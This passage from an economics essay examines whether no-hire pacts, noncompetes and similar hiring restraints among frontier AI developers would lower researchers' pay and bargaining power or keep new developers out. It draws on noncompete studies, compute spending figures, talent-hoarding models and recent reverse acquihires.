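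Some of these reasons point to a larger loss. The colluding firms had about two pacts each on average, so their engineers could still get calls from dozens of other employers. A pact among all the frontier developers would remove almost every comparable bid at once, like C's entry in the example above. Most of the Silicon Valley pacts also let people apply on their own, which a no-hire pact would not.

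On the other hand, a ban on cold calls alone might harm famous researchers less than it harmed ordinary engineers, because the researchers know which companies want them and can call those companies themselves. Investors would also fund many of them to start a company, so even a strict pact would leave them a good alternative unless it blocked spinouts too.

Prager (2023), an early version of the work on shared leaders, reports suggestive evidence that fewer senior employees left colluding firms, while total employment and hiring seemed unaffected. If it was mainly the most senior people who stayed, they may also have lost the most bargaining power, but the result concerns departures and not pay.

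### Evidence from noncompetes

Noncompetes, which remove an outside option in much the same way as a no-hire pact, provide a second body of evidence with far more cases. Johnson, Lavetti and Lipsitz (2023), in *The Labor Market Effects of Legal Restrictions on Worker Mobility*, scored how easily employers could enforce noncompetes in each US state from 1991 to 2014. They found 73 changes in the law, over 90% of them from court decisions. This makes the effect of the law easier to isolate, because a judge ruling on one worker's dispute is less likely than a legislature to be responding to the state of the economy.

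When a state moved from fairly lax enforcement of noncompetes (the 25th percentile) to fairly strict (the 75th), average earnings fell by about 2% compared with nearby states. Johnson and colleagues extrapolate that making noncompetes unenforceable everywhere would raise average earnings by 3.5% to 13.7%. That range is much less certain than the 2% estimate, since few states have come close to such a change.

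Their most useful test of the bargaining argument uses data on workers who have stayed with one employer. In the states with the laxest enforcement, these workers' pay reflects the best job market since they were hired. When the lowest unemployment rate over that period is one percentage point lower, their pay is about 2.8% higher. In the strictest states this link almost disappears, and pay depends more on the job market at the time of hiring. This is what the example predicts if good times bring offers that workers use to win raises. A rival explanation is that good times let people find jobs that suit them better, but strict enforcement would interfere with that too.

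Workers who never signed a noncompete can lose too. Some local labour markets cross a state border, such as the one around St. Louis, which includes parts of Missouri and Illinois. Johnson and colleagues studied 545 border counties in such markets and found that a change in noncompete law on one side of the border affected pay on the other side 76% as much as a change in the workers' own state did.

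Taken alone, the estimate narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.059), but the pattern across counties is consistent with a real spillover. The effect was largest in counties with few of the area's jobs, close to zero where a county had nearly all of them, and smaller in counties away from the border. Johnson and colleagues suggest that strict enforcement leads firms to advertise fewer jobs, partly because recruiters can't easily tell which applicants have signed a noncompete, and that everyone gets fewer offers as a result.

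A no-hire pact might not harm outsiders in this way. Members who can't recruit from one another may make more offers to researchers at start-ups and universities. Herrera-Caicedo and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ferrés and others which found that the Silicon Valley firms advertised more jobs while they were colluding, though with lower benefits. Outsiders' pay could therefore rise or fall, depending on whether this extra demand outweighs the weaker competition among members.

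In July 2015, Hawaii banned noncompetes for technology workers only. *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues, 2022) compared these workers with people in other Hawaiian industries and with technology workers in other states. After the ban, Hawaii's technology workers left their jobs 11% more often, and the pay of new hires rose by about 4%. Pay across all technology workers in the state rose by only 0.7%, probably because the ban did not cover existing contracts.

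Hawaii is one small state, and the data end less than two years after the ban, so the same study also followed workers in 30 states over longer careers. Eight years after starting a job, technology workers in a state with average enforcement had earned 4.6% less in total than similar workers in a state with none. States differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than a change in the law, but both results point in the same direction.

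Not all the evidence shows that noncompetes lower pay. Workers who have signed them earn 5% to 6% more than similar workers who haven't. Other studies find that physicians and chief executives earn more in states that enforce the clauses strictly. Some of these workers may really gain, and educated workers who sign may see faster pay growth, because they can demand something in return and because employers invest more in people who can't leave, for example by sharing client lists or trade secrets.

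The raw gap of 5% to 6% is weak evidence about cause, however, because employers are more likely to ask for a noncompete when a job involves valuable secrets, and such jobs would pay well anyway. Johnson and colleagues cite later work by Balasubramanian and others that allows for plausible selection of this kind and finds that signing lowers pay. The results for physicians and chief executives are harder to dismiss, and frontier researchers resemble those groups in some ways. A researcher at Google DeepMind in London could lose little or even gain from a noncompete, since it offers an opportunity to negotiate that a secret pact between employers does not.

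### Terms other than pay

Frontier researchers also bargain over computing power, freedom to publish, choice of project and time for safety work. A pact could cut their pay sharply without worsening these terms. Suppose a day a week of safety work costs a developer $200,000 a year in lost product work, and a researcher would give up $300,000 in pay to have it. Both gain if the researcher takes the day and accepts $250,000 less. This holds with or without a rival bidder, so in the simplest model a pact lowers the researcher's pay but does not change the time spent on safety work.

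Real employers depart from this model in two ways. Some terms are company policies, such as rules on publication, and one researcher can't buy an exemption. Promises about working conditions are also hard to enforce. A developer can offer a team plenty of computing power and give it to a product team a year later. The researchers are unlikely to sue, so their main remedy is to leave. When Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, he complained, among other things, that his safety team had struggled to get computing power. A no-hire pact would have blocked that move, and OpenAI would have had less reason to worry about losing him.

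Computing power has become a large part of what recruits ask for. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told The Information in July 2025 that people he was recruiting wanted as few subordinates and as many chips as possible. Most of the benefit goes to the researcher, who can run more experiments and build a stronger reputation. The public also has a stake in how the chips are used, since more computing for a safety team may reduce risk, while more for a team that builds stronger models may speed up the race between AI developers.

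Freedom to publish matters to researchers and to the public. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of papers and would hold back some of its work on generative AI for six months. Researchers lose recognition and some bargaining power under such rules, because other employers use papers to identify good researchers. Outsiders lose the chance to check the work and build on it. They may also benefit from the delay, because less careful developers can't use a method while it stays secret.

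The public interest is clearer when a company has a motive to hide its researchers' findings. In December 2025 Wired reported that the economist Tom Cunningham had left OpenAI, writing in a parting message that his team was torn between rigorous analysis and advocacy for the company. Economists in that position may still get their findings out if they can move to a rival that will publish their work. If no rival can hire them, they can go to a university, but usually for much less money and without the company's data.

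A researcher's choice of project mostly affects the researcher. Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, announced in November 2025 that he was leaving to found a company around his own approach to AI, which differs from the large language models that most developers build. He could raise money for a company, but few junior researchers can. The public may benefit if researchers pursue a wider range of ideas, though nobody can say in advance which ideas will be safer.

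Time for safety work is the bargaining term that affects the public most. If that work prevents an accident, nearly all the benefit goes to people outside the negotiation, and neither the developer nor the researcher has to consider that benefit when deciding how much time to set aside. Researchers who care about safety partly make up for this by accepting less pay or threatening to leave. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, which Curi described in 2026, shows that some researchers will give up a job over safety practices, but not how often threats to leave win more time for safety work.

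Lost pay is mainly a transfer from researchers to their employers' shareholders, and a real reduction in the risk of catastrophe would easily justify it. But lost safety work would add to the risk that a pact is supposed to reduce. Developers that joined for safety reasons could promise to protect that work, or even to expand it with the money they saved on pay, but under the pact their researchers would have fewer ways to hold them to the promise.

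## When a hiring restraint keeps new developers out

A researcher who can't move to a rival may still be able to join or found a new company. The safety argument works only if a hiring restraint prevents that too.

### Why incumbents might raise a newcomer's costs

A barrier to entry is a cost or obstacle that new firms face and established firms do not. Some economists use the term more broadly, for anything that lets established firms keep earning high profits without attracting newcomers. A hiring restraint can be a barrier even in the narrow sense, because incumbents already have their researchers and a newcomer has to recruit its own.

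Steven Salop and David Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) explains why established firms might want such a barrier. A firm that sells below cost to drive out a competitor loses money at once and recovers it only if the competitor leaves. Making the competitor's inputs more expensive is safer because the competitor then has to charge more or sell less, which benefits the established firm straight away even if the competitor survives. The tactic can be profitable even when it raises the established firm's own costs, as long as the market price rises by more than the firm's average cost does.

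Suppose a restraint adds $1 million to the cost of recruiting a researcher from an incumbent. A start-up that hires 80% of its researchers from incumbents pays an extra $800,000 per recruit on average. An incumbent that trains most of its own researchers and hires 10% from other incumbents pays an extra $100,000.

It is less obvious why a researcher would agree to a contract that keeps newcomers out. Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton's *Contracts as a Barrier to Entry* (1987) offers an answer. Their model of a seller and a customer also applies to an employer and a researcher. Suppose a researcher is worth $2 million a year to an incumbent, with all sums measured above what the researcher could earn outside AI. A start-up may appear later, and the researcher's value to it is equally likely to be anything from zero to $4 million.

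With no contract, the start-up enters whenever it values the researcher at more than $2 million, which is half the time. It then pays $2 million, because the incumbent will bid up to that amount. The other half of the time, it stays out and the incumbent pays nothing extra. The researcher and the incumbent each gain $1 million on average.

Now the incumbent offers a salary of $1 million with a $2 million fee for leaving. The researcher gets $1 million for certain and so is no worse off. The start-up must cover the salary and the fee, so it enters only if it values the researcher at more than $3 million, which happens a quarter of the time. The incumbent's average gain rises to $1.25 million because it collects the fee whenever the researcher leaves. A start-up that values the researcher at $2.5 million stays out, even though the researcher would have been more useful there than at the incumbent.

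A noncompete that a new employer can pay to lift works like this fee. Researchers may therefore sign one willingly, and even benefit from it, while it harms start-ups and customers who had no part in the negotiation. This result depends on the incumbent not knowing how much the start-up would pay. If it knew, it would set the fee just low enough for the start-up to pay it.

### Three restraints compared

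Suppose a researcher at developer A is thinking of joining a start-up. The following numbers are invented, and serve only to show how different restraints would affect the decision:

- A pays $3 million a year while developer B is free to bid for its staff, and $2 million when B is not.
- The start-up pays $0.5 million a year for two years. It then has a 20% chance of succeeding, a 30% chance of selling itself to an incumbent, which gives the researcher $5 million, and a 50% chance of failing.
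- The researcher works for three more years. An incumbent or a successful start-up pays the same as A, and other jobs pay $1 million.

Without a restraint, staying at A brings in $15 million over the five years. Leaving brings in $1 million from the start-up, $9 million from the three later years and an average of $1.5 million from the possible sale, or $11.5 million. For leaving to pay as much as staying, the researcher's shares must make up the remaining $3.5 million on average. Since they pay out only one time in five, they must be worth $17.5 million if the start-up succeeds. The table shows what the shares must be worth under each of three restraints.

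| Restraint | Pay at A | What the shares must be worth | When the researcher can start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3 million | $17.5 million | At once |
| No-hire pact: A and B don't hire from each other | $2 million | $7.5 million | At once |
| No-return pact: A and B also refuse to rehire leavers or buy their start-ups | $2 million | $27 million | At once |
| Noncompetes: A's staff may not work for any competitor for a year | $2 million | $32.5 million | After a year |

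The no-hire pact makes the start-up's recruiting much cheaper, because the researcher gives up less by leaving. It may also bring the start-up more applicants, since people who are unhappy at A can no longer go to B. The saving could be smaller in practice, because A still gains more than $2 million a year from the researcher and can offer a raise to anyone who threatens to leave. If it always does so, the start-up has to offer more than the researcher is worth to A, just as it would without the pact.

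Losing the possible sale adds $7.5 million to what the shares must be worth, and the no-return pact adds another $12 million by removing the fallback of going back to an incumbent. Someone who dislikes risk would want more. But the pact removes the fallback only if it covers nearly every good employer. If a third developer would take people back at $2 million a year, the shares need to be worth only $15 million, which is less than with no restraint. The most famous researchers may not need a fallback, because investors would probably fund their next company too.

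The noncompete differs from the two pacts because the start-up can't get around it by paying the researcher more. The example assumes that the researcher first spends a year in a $1 million job, and that this delay halves the start-up's chances of success and of a sale. The halving accounts for most of the $32.5 million. If the delay did no harm, $12.5 million would be enough.

A delay probably does a lot of harm to a new AI developer. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, a team with year-old methods needs almost three times as much computing as one with current methods. Noncompetes would therefore be the most effective way to keep newcomers out, but California does not enforce them. Incumbents there would need something like the no-return pact, which works only if the other major employers join.

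### Companies founded by incumbents' staff

These differences matter in AI because one of today's largest developers began as a spinout. Dario Amodei left OpenAI to start Anthropic in early 2021, more than 18 months before the release of ChatGPT (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026, *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*). By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). It had raised a total of $141 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic plans to sell about 801 million new shares to the public at $70 to $78 each, which would raise another $56 billion to $63 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*).

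A one-year noncompete might not have stopped Anthropic, because there was little commercial competition in 2021 and a year's delay would have hurt it less than it would hurt a start-up now. A no-return pact might also have had little effect, if the founders left over safety and did not plan to go back.

Many people have since followed the same route. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) describes a wave of "neolabs", new companies that aim to build very advanced AI. People from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic started many of them. OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, co-founded Thinking Machines Lab, and its former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, co-founded Safe Superintelligence.

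David Silver left DeepMind to lead Ineffable Intelligence in London. In April 2026 the company raised $1.1 billion in its first large funding round, which valued it at $5 billion and was the largest such round ever in Europe. By September it had recruited four of Silver's former DeepMind colleagues, despite DeepMind's noncompetes. It is unclear whether any of them had to wait before joining, but the clauses evidently did not stop the company from forming.

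A researcher with 1% of a $5 billion company like Ineffable has shares worth $50 million on paper, well above the $27 million in the example. A no-return pact would remove the fallback, but it would probably not deter people with offers like that. It would do more to deter researchers whose ideas are less fashionable or who are less well known.

No careful count of these spinouts seems to exist. Keenable's *51 startups by frontier-lab alumni have raised $10M+* (2026) lists 51 companies founded by people from six leading developers, which had raised a total of about $74 billion by early September. Software compiled the list and nobody checked it. The total can't include everything Anthropic has raised, and the list covers start-ups in any industry, so it is a better measure of how easily researchers can get funding than of how many new frontier developers there are.

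Few new developers meet that stricter measure. The research organisation Epoch AI counts OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceX's AI division as the five developers at the frontier of computing power in late 2025. None of the neolabs is among them. People who leave an incumbent can often start a well-funded company, but so far Anthropic is the clearest case of such a company catching up with the one its founders left.

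### What happened when noncompetes became stricter

Changes in state law provide the best evidence on whether hiring restraints keep new firms out. This evidence applies directly to noncompetes but is a poor guide to the effects of a no-hire pact, and nobody seems to have measured the effect of a ban on rehiring.

Kang and Fleming (2020), in *Non‐competes, business dynamism, and concentration*, studied a Florida law that took effect in July 1996. Under the law, courts could no longer refuse to enforce a noncompete on the grounds that it would cause the worker economic hardship. The law also shifted the burden of proof towards workers. Together, these changes took Florida from moderate enforcement to the strictest in the country. Kang and Fleming compared the state's metropolitan areas with those in other states for three years before and after the change.

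Relative to the other states, firms with fewer than 50 employees opened 5.6% fewer new establishments, such as offices or shops, while firms with more than 1,000 employees opened 8.5% more. The large firms' share of employment, about 41% before the law, rose by two percentage points. Most of the change came from growth at large firms, since employment at small firms stayed almost the same.

Large firms have several ways to deal with strict noncompetes. They can pay a recruit's former employer to waive the clause, and they can afford lawyers. They can also put the recruit in a division that doesn't compete with the former employer until the clause expires. A company like Google could do this with an AI researcher, but a start-up with one product has no other division to use. However, Kang and Fleming note that workers may prefer a start-up because it is less likely to sue them when they leave.

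The gain for large firms is better established than the loss for small ones. Kang and Fleming also compared only the seven metropolitan areas near Florida's border, where local conditions are more alike. The large firms' gain was larger in this comparison, but the fall in openings by small firms shrank to 0.2%, which is indistinguishable from zero. That estimate is imprecise because it relies on so few areas.

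Another difficulty is that some large firms may have chosen Florida over Georgia. If every state had changed its law at once, those moves would have cancelled out. The data also cover the whole economy, so software can't be separated from other industries. Kang and Fleming checked for other explanations, such as a new state development agency and a shift in Florida's politics, and found little sign of either. But they present Florida as a single case study.

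*The Impact of Restricting Labor Mobility on Corporate Investment and Entrepreneurship* (Jeffers, 2018) covers more states and the kind of workers who matter here. This draft uses seven state supreme court rulings and one new law, all between 2009 and 2013, most of which made noncompetes easier to enforce. Jeffers combined these legal changes with the job histories of 52 million American LinkedIn users and compared firms in the affected states with firms in the same industry elsewhere.

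When enforcement of noncompetes became stricter, the share of employees who left public companies each year fell by 0.7 percentage points, or 8% of the usual rate. Moves within the same industry fell by 12%, as one would expect if noncompetes were the cause. Workers in knowledge-intensive jobs, such as engineering and research, accounted for most of the decline. The number of new firms in knowledge-intensive sectors fell by 17%. The drop was only 6% in technology, compared with 28% in education and training, so the 17% figure may overstate the effect on AI.

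Existing firms, meanwhile, invested more. Knowledge-intensive public companies spent an extra $8,000 to $10,000 a year for every $100,000 of buildings and equipment they already owned. Jeffers' explanation is that costly equipment and skilled staff depend on each other, so a company gains more from an expensive computer if the programmers who can use it are likely to stay.

Jeffers's estimates imply about $6 billion of extra investment and nearly 3,000 fewer new firms across the affected states, or about $2 million of investment per missing firm. This is a rough calculation. LinkedIn captured only about 5% of new firms, so Jeffers had to multiply the measured loss by about 20, and the investment figure leaves out private companies. The draft's conclusion also gives $1.5 million per missing firm instead of $2 million. The version published in *The Review of Financial Studies* (Jeffers 2024)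 also reports fewer departures, fewer new firms and more investment by established ones.

This is the best support for premise 2 of the safety argument, that a restraint would leave fewer, stronger developers. Fewer companies enter, and existing ones invest more because they expect to keep the staff who make the investment worthwhile. Frontier developers have the mix of expensive machines and scarce staff that Jeffers describes.

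But higher investment does not necessarily make a company better at research. *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) also used changes in state law and found that stricter enforcement led firms to spend more on research and development. Yet the number of patents fell, which the paper concludes was a real loss of innovation. Inventors changed jobs less often, so ideas spread more slowly. This fits He and Wintoki's finding that firms relying on knowledge workers became more productive when states weakened noncompetes. Someone who wants AI to advance more slowly might welcome the loss of innovation, but they would then be arguing for weaker developers.

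A restraint would probably not make frontier developers invest much more than they already do, either. Rijo reports that Anthropic has signed about $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic signed these while its staff were free to leave for any competitor, so fear of losing researchers does not seem to be holding this investment back. A no-hire pact would reduce that fear less than a noncompete does, because researchers could still leave for a start-up.

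### People or computing power

A hiring restraint can reduce the number of frontier developers only if newcomers could otherwise reach the frontier. If they can't afford enough computing power, freeing researchers to join them would make little difference.

Computing already costs AI developers more than everything else combined. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* reaches that conclusion for the three companies with usable figures. The breakdown, from Epoch AI, covers 2025:

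| Company and period | Total spending | Share on computing | Share on staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, full year | $9.7 billion | 70% | At most 30%, including other costs |
| MiniMax, first nine months | $314 million | 57% | 15% |
| Z.ai, first half | $312 million | 62% | 23% |

The Anthropic figures come from press reports of its projections, while the two Chinese companies published theirs when they listed their shares. Anthropic's spending has since grown. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, it spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Ineffable's $1.1 billion would last about ten days at the 2026 rate.

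If a restraint raised pay by half at a start-up with 50 researchers earning $3 million each, it would add $75 million a year to the start-up's costs. That is less than 0.2% of the computing bill for a company trying to match Anthropic's current spending of about $40 billion a year. Higher pay alone would therefore not keep out a start-up that could afford to compete at that level. To keep it out, a restraint would have to prevent it from hiring the researchers, as noncompetes do for a time.

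Incumbents often buy computing power on better terms than start-ups can, though it is not clearly a barrier to entry in the narrow sense, since incumbents have to buy it too. In the third quarter, Anthropic used $5.0 billion of computing under short-term deals, and told investors that this cost significantly more than the same capacity under its multi-year contracts. A start-up that can't commit to years of payments would have to pay the higher price for all its computing. It may also struggle to find capacity. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies expected to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026, and that even this would not meet demand.

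Newcomers can still buy computing power, however. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI computing power probably goes to users other than the frontier developers, so a start-up with enough money could in principle bid for it. Incumbents also sell some of it. Ineffable gets computing power from Google Cloud, even though Silver and several of his colleagues came from Google DeepMind. Ineffable therefore depends partly on a competitor, which could make it harder for the company to grow even if no restraint on hiring existed.

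Smaller developers can also stay fairly close to the leaders. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that a model from Z.ai had the best cybersecurity score of any downloadable model, matching what the best closed models had achieved six or seven months earlier. In 2025, Z.ai spent a small fraction of what Anthropic did, though its spending has probably risen since. Cybersecurity is only one skill, and a company half a year behind may not count as a frontier developer. But it is close enough to put pressure on the companies ahead, and that pressure is what matters for race dynamics.

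Experienced researchers help a company get by with less computing, so the two barriers are connected. Developers use most of their research computing to find out what works. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went on the final training of the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, basic research and generating training data. A competitor that already knew which experiments had succeeded could get the same result for much less money.

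Suppose a well-chosen group of recruits lets a start-up skip half of the $4.5 billion of other work. That would save $2.25 billion, far more than any plausible difference in pay. If a noncompete keeps those recruits away for a year, the start-up has to buy the extra computing or fall behind. A start-up with $1 billion might never train a competitive model. The noncompete would then matter most to the companies that can least afford to replace the recruits' knowledge with computing. The recruits could not legally bring everything they know, though, because they would have to avoid using trade secrets.

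Researchers also help to raise money. Investors gave Ineffable $1.1 billion largely because of who was starting it. A restraint that kept such people from leaving their employers would stop a company like this before it faced the computing problem. Most new companies will probably never solve that problem, so many of the start-ups a restraint stopped would not have reached the frontier anyway. A restraint would reduce the number of frontier developers only by stopping the few that might have reached it, perhaps by finding a method that needs less computing.

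AI's growing role in research may shift the balance further towards computing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, AI agents in the company's research organisation ran for 3.1 working days for every day its people worked, up from less than one before June. An hour of an agent's running time is not necessarily worth an hour of a researcher's. According to Rijo, Anthropic told investors in November that it might soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

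If agents can do much of the work, a start-up needs fewer researchers, and restricting hiring is less likely to keep it out. But the start-up has to pay for the agents. In August, the heaviest tenth of users at OpenAI each used more than $7,000 of computing a day at outside customers' prices. Ten such researchers working 250 days a year would use at least $17.5 million of computing, which a well-funded start-up can afford. Epoch AI found that usage by OpenAI's researchers had recently been doubling roughly every month. After four more doublings, the same team's computing would cost $280 million a year, a quarter of what Ineffable raised. OpenAI expects that computing may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease.

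The agents do not yet replace the most valuable people. OpenAI's researchers still set priorities and judge which results to pursue, and high-level planning makes up very little of what the agents produce. Even among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed human intervention. A researcher who directs many agents well may be worth more to a start-up than one who worked alone, and harder to replace. As long as that is true, noncompetes on a small number of senior people could do much to keep a newcomer out, even if everyone else were free to leave.

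## Whether open bidding for researchers also protects the largest developers

A hiring pact entrenches incumbents further only if they would be less secure without it. A defender of the pact could argue that open bidding also protects incumbents, because only the richest companies can match the highest offers, and these companies can hire away the founders of any start-up that looks dangerous and hire some people mainly to keep them from rivals. If all of that is true, newcomers have little to lose from a hiring restraint.

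### Outbidding start-ups

Five pay packages the size of Meta's largest reported offer in 2025 would use up a third of Ineffable's $1.1 billion in the first year. A start-up can offer its own shares instead, but these may end up worthless, while Meta's shares are easy to sell.

Among frontier developers, the richest company doesn't always win the competition for researchers. Google earns far more than OpenAI or Anthropic, yet it has lost leading researchers to both. Money gives large developers a clearer advantage over start-ups.

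An incumbent may also be willing to pay an inventor more than it gains from the inventor's work. Akcigit and Goldschlag (2023) model this in *Where Have All the "Creative Talents" Gone?* To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose an incumbent earns $100 million from a product. An inventor has an idea that would raise this to $130 million but cost $50 million to develop. A start-up that developed the idea would take over the market and make $80 million. The incumbent would lose $20 million by developing the idea, because its earnings would rise by only $30 million. But it would lose the full $100 million if the start-up developed it, so it can outbid the start-up for the inventor and then shelve the idea.

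Akcigit and Goldschlag studied the job histories of more than 760,000 American inventors. When an incumbent rather than a young firm hired an inventor, the inventor's earnings rose by 12.6% and their inventive output fell by 6% to 11%. Incumbents here are firms more than 20 years old with over 1,000 employees. They employed 48% of all inventors in 2000 and about 57% in 2016.

These results fit the model, but they don't prove that incumbents shelve good ideas. Choo (2026), in *Scarce Inputs and the Growth of Innovative Firms*, points out that nobody can observe what the same inventor would have produced elsewhere. Inventors choose their employers, and a young firm might have lacked the equipment to develop the idea. A lack of equipment is a serious possibility in AI, where many ideas take a lot of computing power to test. Frontier developers also have less reason to shelve an idea, since another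 developer may soon find it.

Choo suggests checking whether a company gives the people it keeps funded projects to work on. For an AI developer, the best evidence would probably be how much computing power those people get. A company that hires a well-known researcher and provides few chips looks more like it is hoarding talent than one that starts a large project, though outsiders can rarely see which has happened.

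Incumbents can also hurt start-ups by raising pay across the field. *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction* (Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti, 2025) models an incumbent that sets the pay of researchers in its industry. A start-up enters only if its chance of success, multiplied by the profit from success, covers that pay. If success would bring $1 billion in profit and the researchers cost $100 million, start-ups with at least a 10% chance of success will enter. If the incumbent's hiring raises the cost to $200 million, only those with at least a 20% chance will.

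The incumbent also has an opposite motive, which is to use its monopsony power to pay less. Overpaying is the better strategy when entry is expensive, start-ups are inefficient at research and each innovation adds little. It also works best when higher pay draws few new people into the field. Using patents from 1970 to 2019, Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues estimate that when the value of a field's patents rises by 1%, the number of inventors working in it rises by only 0.14%. They also find that industries where incumbents spend more on research later have fewer new firms, especially where researchers are hard to replace. This is a correlation, and incumbents might spend more in industries that are hard to enter anyway.

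The model assumes one incumbent per industry, so it may not apply well to AI, which has several. A frontier developer that overpaid researchers to keep start-ups out would bear the whole cost but share the benefit with the other frontier developers. High pay in AI is probably due more to these developers bidding against one another. But if defensive hiring does explain some of it, a pact that lowered pay would help start-ups at the researchers' expense.

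### Hiring people to deny them to a rival

A firm hoards talent when it employs people who would be more productive elsewhere. Benkert, Letina and Liu (2025) show in *Startup Acquisitions* why a firm might do this through an acquihire, a deal made mainly to obtain a company's staff. One of their examples is Drop.io, a popular file-sharing service. Facebook bought the service in 2010, promptly closed it and gave Drop.io's chief executive a job.

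In the model, two firms compete in one market, and a start-up operates in a different one. The start-up doesn't threaten either firm, but its staff could make one of them stronger. One firm discovers the start-up first and learns whether it could use the staff well itself, but not whether its rival could.

Suppose each firm earns $100 million and the start-up is worth $20 million on its own, so that is the price. The first firm could not use the staff well, and they would add only $10 million to its profit. If the rival could use them well, they would cost the first firm $30 million in lost profit. Buying the start-up means losing $10 million for certain. Not buying it means losing $30 million if the rival turns out to be a good match. The first firm therefore buys if it thinks the chance of that is at least one in three. In general, it buys when:

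chance that the rival is a good match ≥ (price − own gain) / loss if the rival hires the staff

The start-up is worth $20 million, but the purchase produces a gain of only $10 million. The waste is even larger if the rival was in fact a good match.

A firm that buys a patent it can't use well can sell or license it to the rival. It can't do the same with staff, so it can only try to stop them from leaving. Benkert and colleagues find that hoarding becomes more likely when a start-up has both good staff and useful technology, because the buyer can recover part of the price by selling the technology.

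Dominant firms have a stronger motive to hoard staff. Suppose the first firm earns $150 million instead of $100 million, and the staff affect its profit by the same percentages as before. They would add $15 million, and losing them to a good match would cost $45 million. The firm buys the start-up if the chance of a good match is at least one in nine. A larger firm has more to lose from a stronger rival and can spread any improvement over more customers. A monopolist with no likely challenger lacks this motive because it has no rival to keep the staff from.

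Adding a third firm makes it more likely that some rival could use the staff well, but each firm also earns less and so has less to lose. Benkert and colleagues give an example in which hoarding happens with three firms but not with two. The table extends their formulas to four and five firms. It uses a 20% chance that any one rival is a good match, because the paper's results require that figure, although its printed figure is 10%. The staff add nothing to the first firm's profit in this example, so it hoards if the expected loss is greater than the price.

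| Firms | Chance that some rival is a good match | Loss if that rival hires the staff | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 2.67 | 0.533 |
| 3 | 36% | 1.50 | 0.540 |
| 4 | 49% | 0.96 | 0.468 |
| 5 | 59% | 0.67 | 0.394 |

The difference in hoarding between two firms and three is tiny, so the example shows only that more competition may not reduce hoarding right away. The drop in hoarding from three firms to five is larger, and with very many firms hoarding disappears. If a restraint reduced the number of frontier developers from five to three, the remaining firms would have more reason to hoard, at least in this example.

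The model fits obscure start-ups better than famous ones. It depends on one firm finding the staff before its rival does and the founders accepting the lowest price they would take. When both firms can bid at once, the one that can use the staff better usually wins. Founders with bargaining power make hoarding expensive because they can hold out for a better offer from the rival. If the founders in the two-firm example got half the gains from a deal, the first firm would need a one-in-two chance of a good match instead of one in three. Every frontier developer knows who the leading AI founders are, and those founders bargain hard. Hoarding may therefore be more common in deals for small, little-known teams than in the deals that make the news.

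### Reverse acquihires

In a reverse acquihire, the buyer hires a start-up's leaders and licenses its technology without buying the company. In July 2025, Google agreed to pay $2.4 billion for such a deal with Windsurf, which made an AI coding assistant. Google hired the chief executive, Varun Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and the research team, and received a non-exclusive licence to Windsurf's technology. The start-up Cognition AI bought the rest of Windsurf later that month. Google wanted to make Gemini better at coding, so it had an obvious use for the team, but it is impossible to tell whether the team would have achieved more at Windsurf.

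Scale AI, which prepares the data that developers use to train models, did worse. In June 2025, Meta paid more than $14 billion for 49% of the company and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new AI lab. Within weeks, Scale AI cut 200 employees and stopped working with 500 contractors. Its largest customer, Google, left along with many others because they now saw Scale AI as part of a competitor.

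These details come from a February 2026 letter in which U.S. Senators Elizabeth Warren, Ron Wyden and Richard Blumenthal urged the FTC and DOJ to examine such deals and to block or reverse any that broke competition law. The senators call them "de facto mergers" and suspect that the companies chose this form to avoid scrutiny. They also list earlier deals. In March 2024, Microsoft paid about $650 million for access to Inflection AI's models and hired most of its staff. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept that June, and Google made one with Character.AI in August.

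The FTC's chair announced in January 2026 that the agency would investigate acquihires. By September, the Justice Department was examining whether Nvidia had structured its $20 billion deal with the chip company Groq to avoid a review (Stanciuc, *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, 2026).

The senators' letter prompted a panel discussion at the American Bar Association in May 2026, which McKee and Alhorr summarise in *Acquihires and Labor Markets* (2026). The panellists mostly defended the deals. One panellist, Laura-Lucia Richter, works for Google, which made two of the deals.

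The main argument for such deals is that they reward founders and investors, which encourages people to start companies. Ryan Quillian, a competition lawyer, warned that too much scrutiny could discourage investment by removing one way to sell a company. This is plausible, since the prospect of a sale makes the risk of failure easier to accept. But a start-up that ends in a deal with Google or Meta does not become an independent rival to them. Easier exits could therefore increase the number of start-ups without increasing the number of frontier developers.

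The reward may not reach ordinary staff either. Christopher Stanton, an economist at Harvard Business School, acknowledged that start-ups could find it harder to recruit if people expect a deal to leave them out. A start-up would then have to offer recruits more in some other way. Stanton expects employment contracts to change so that staff share in these deals, which would solve much of the problem.

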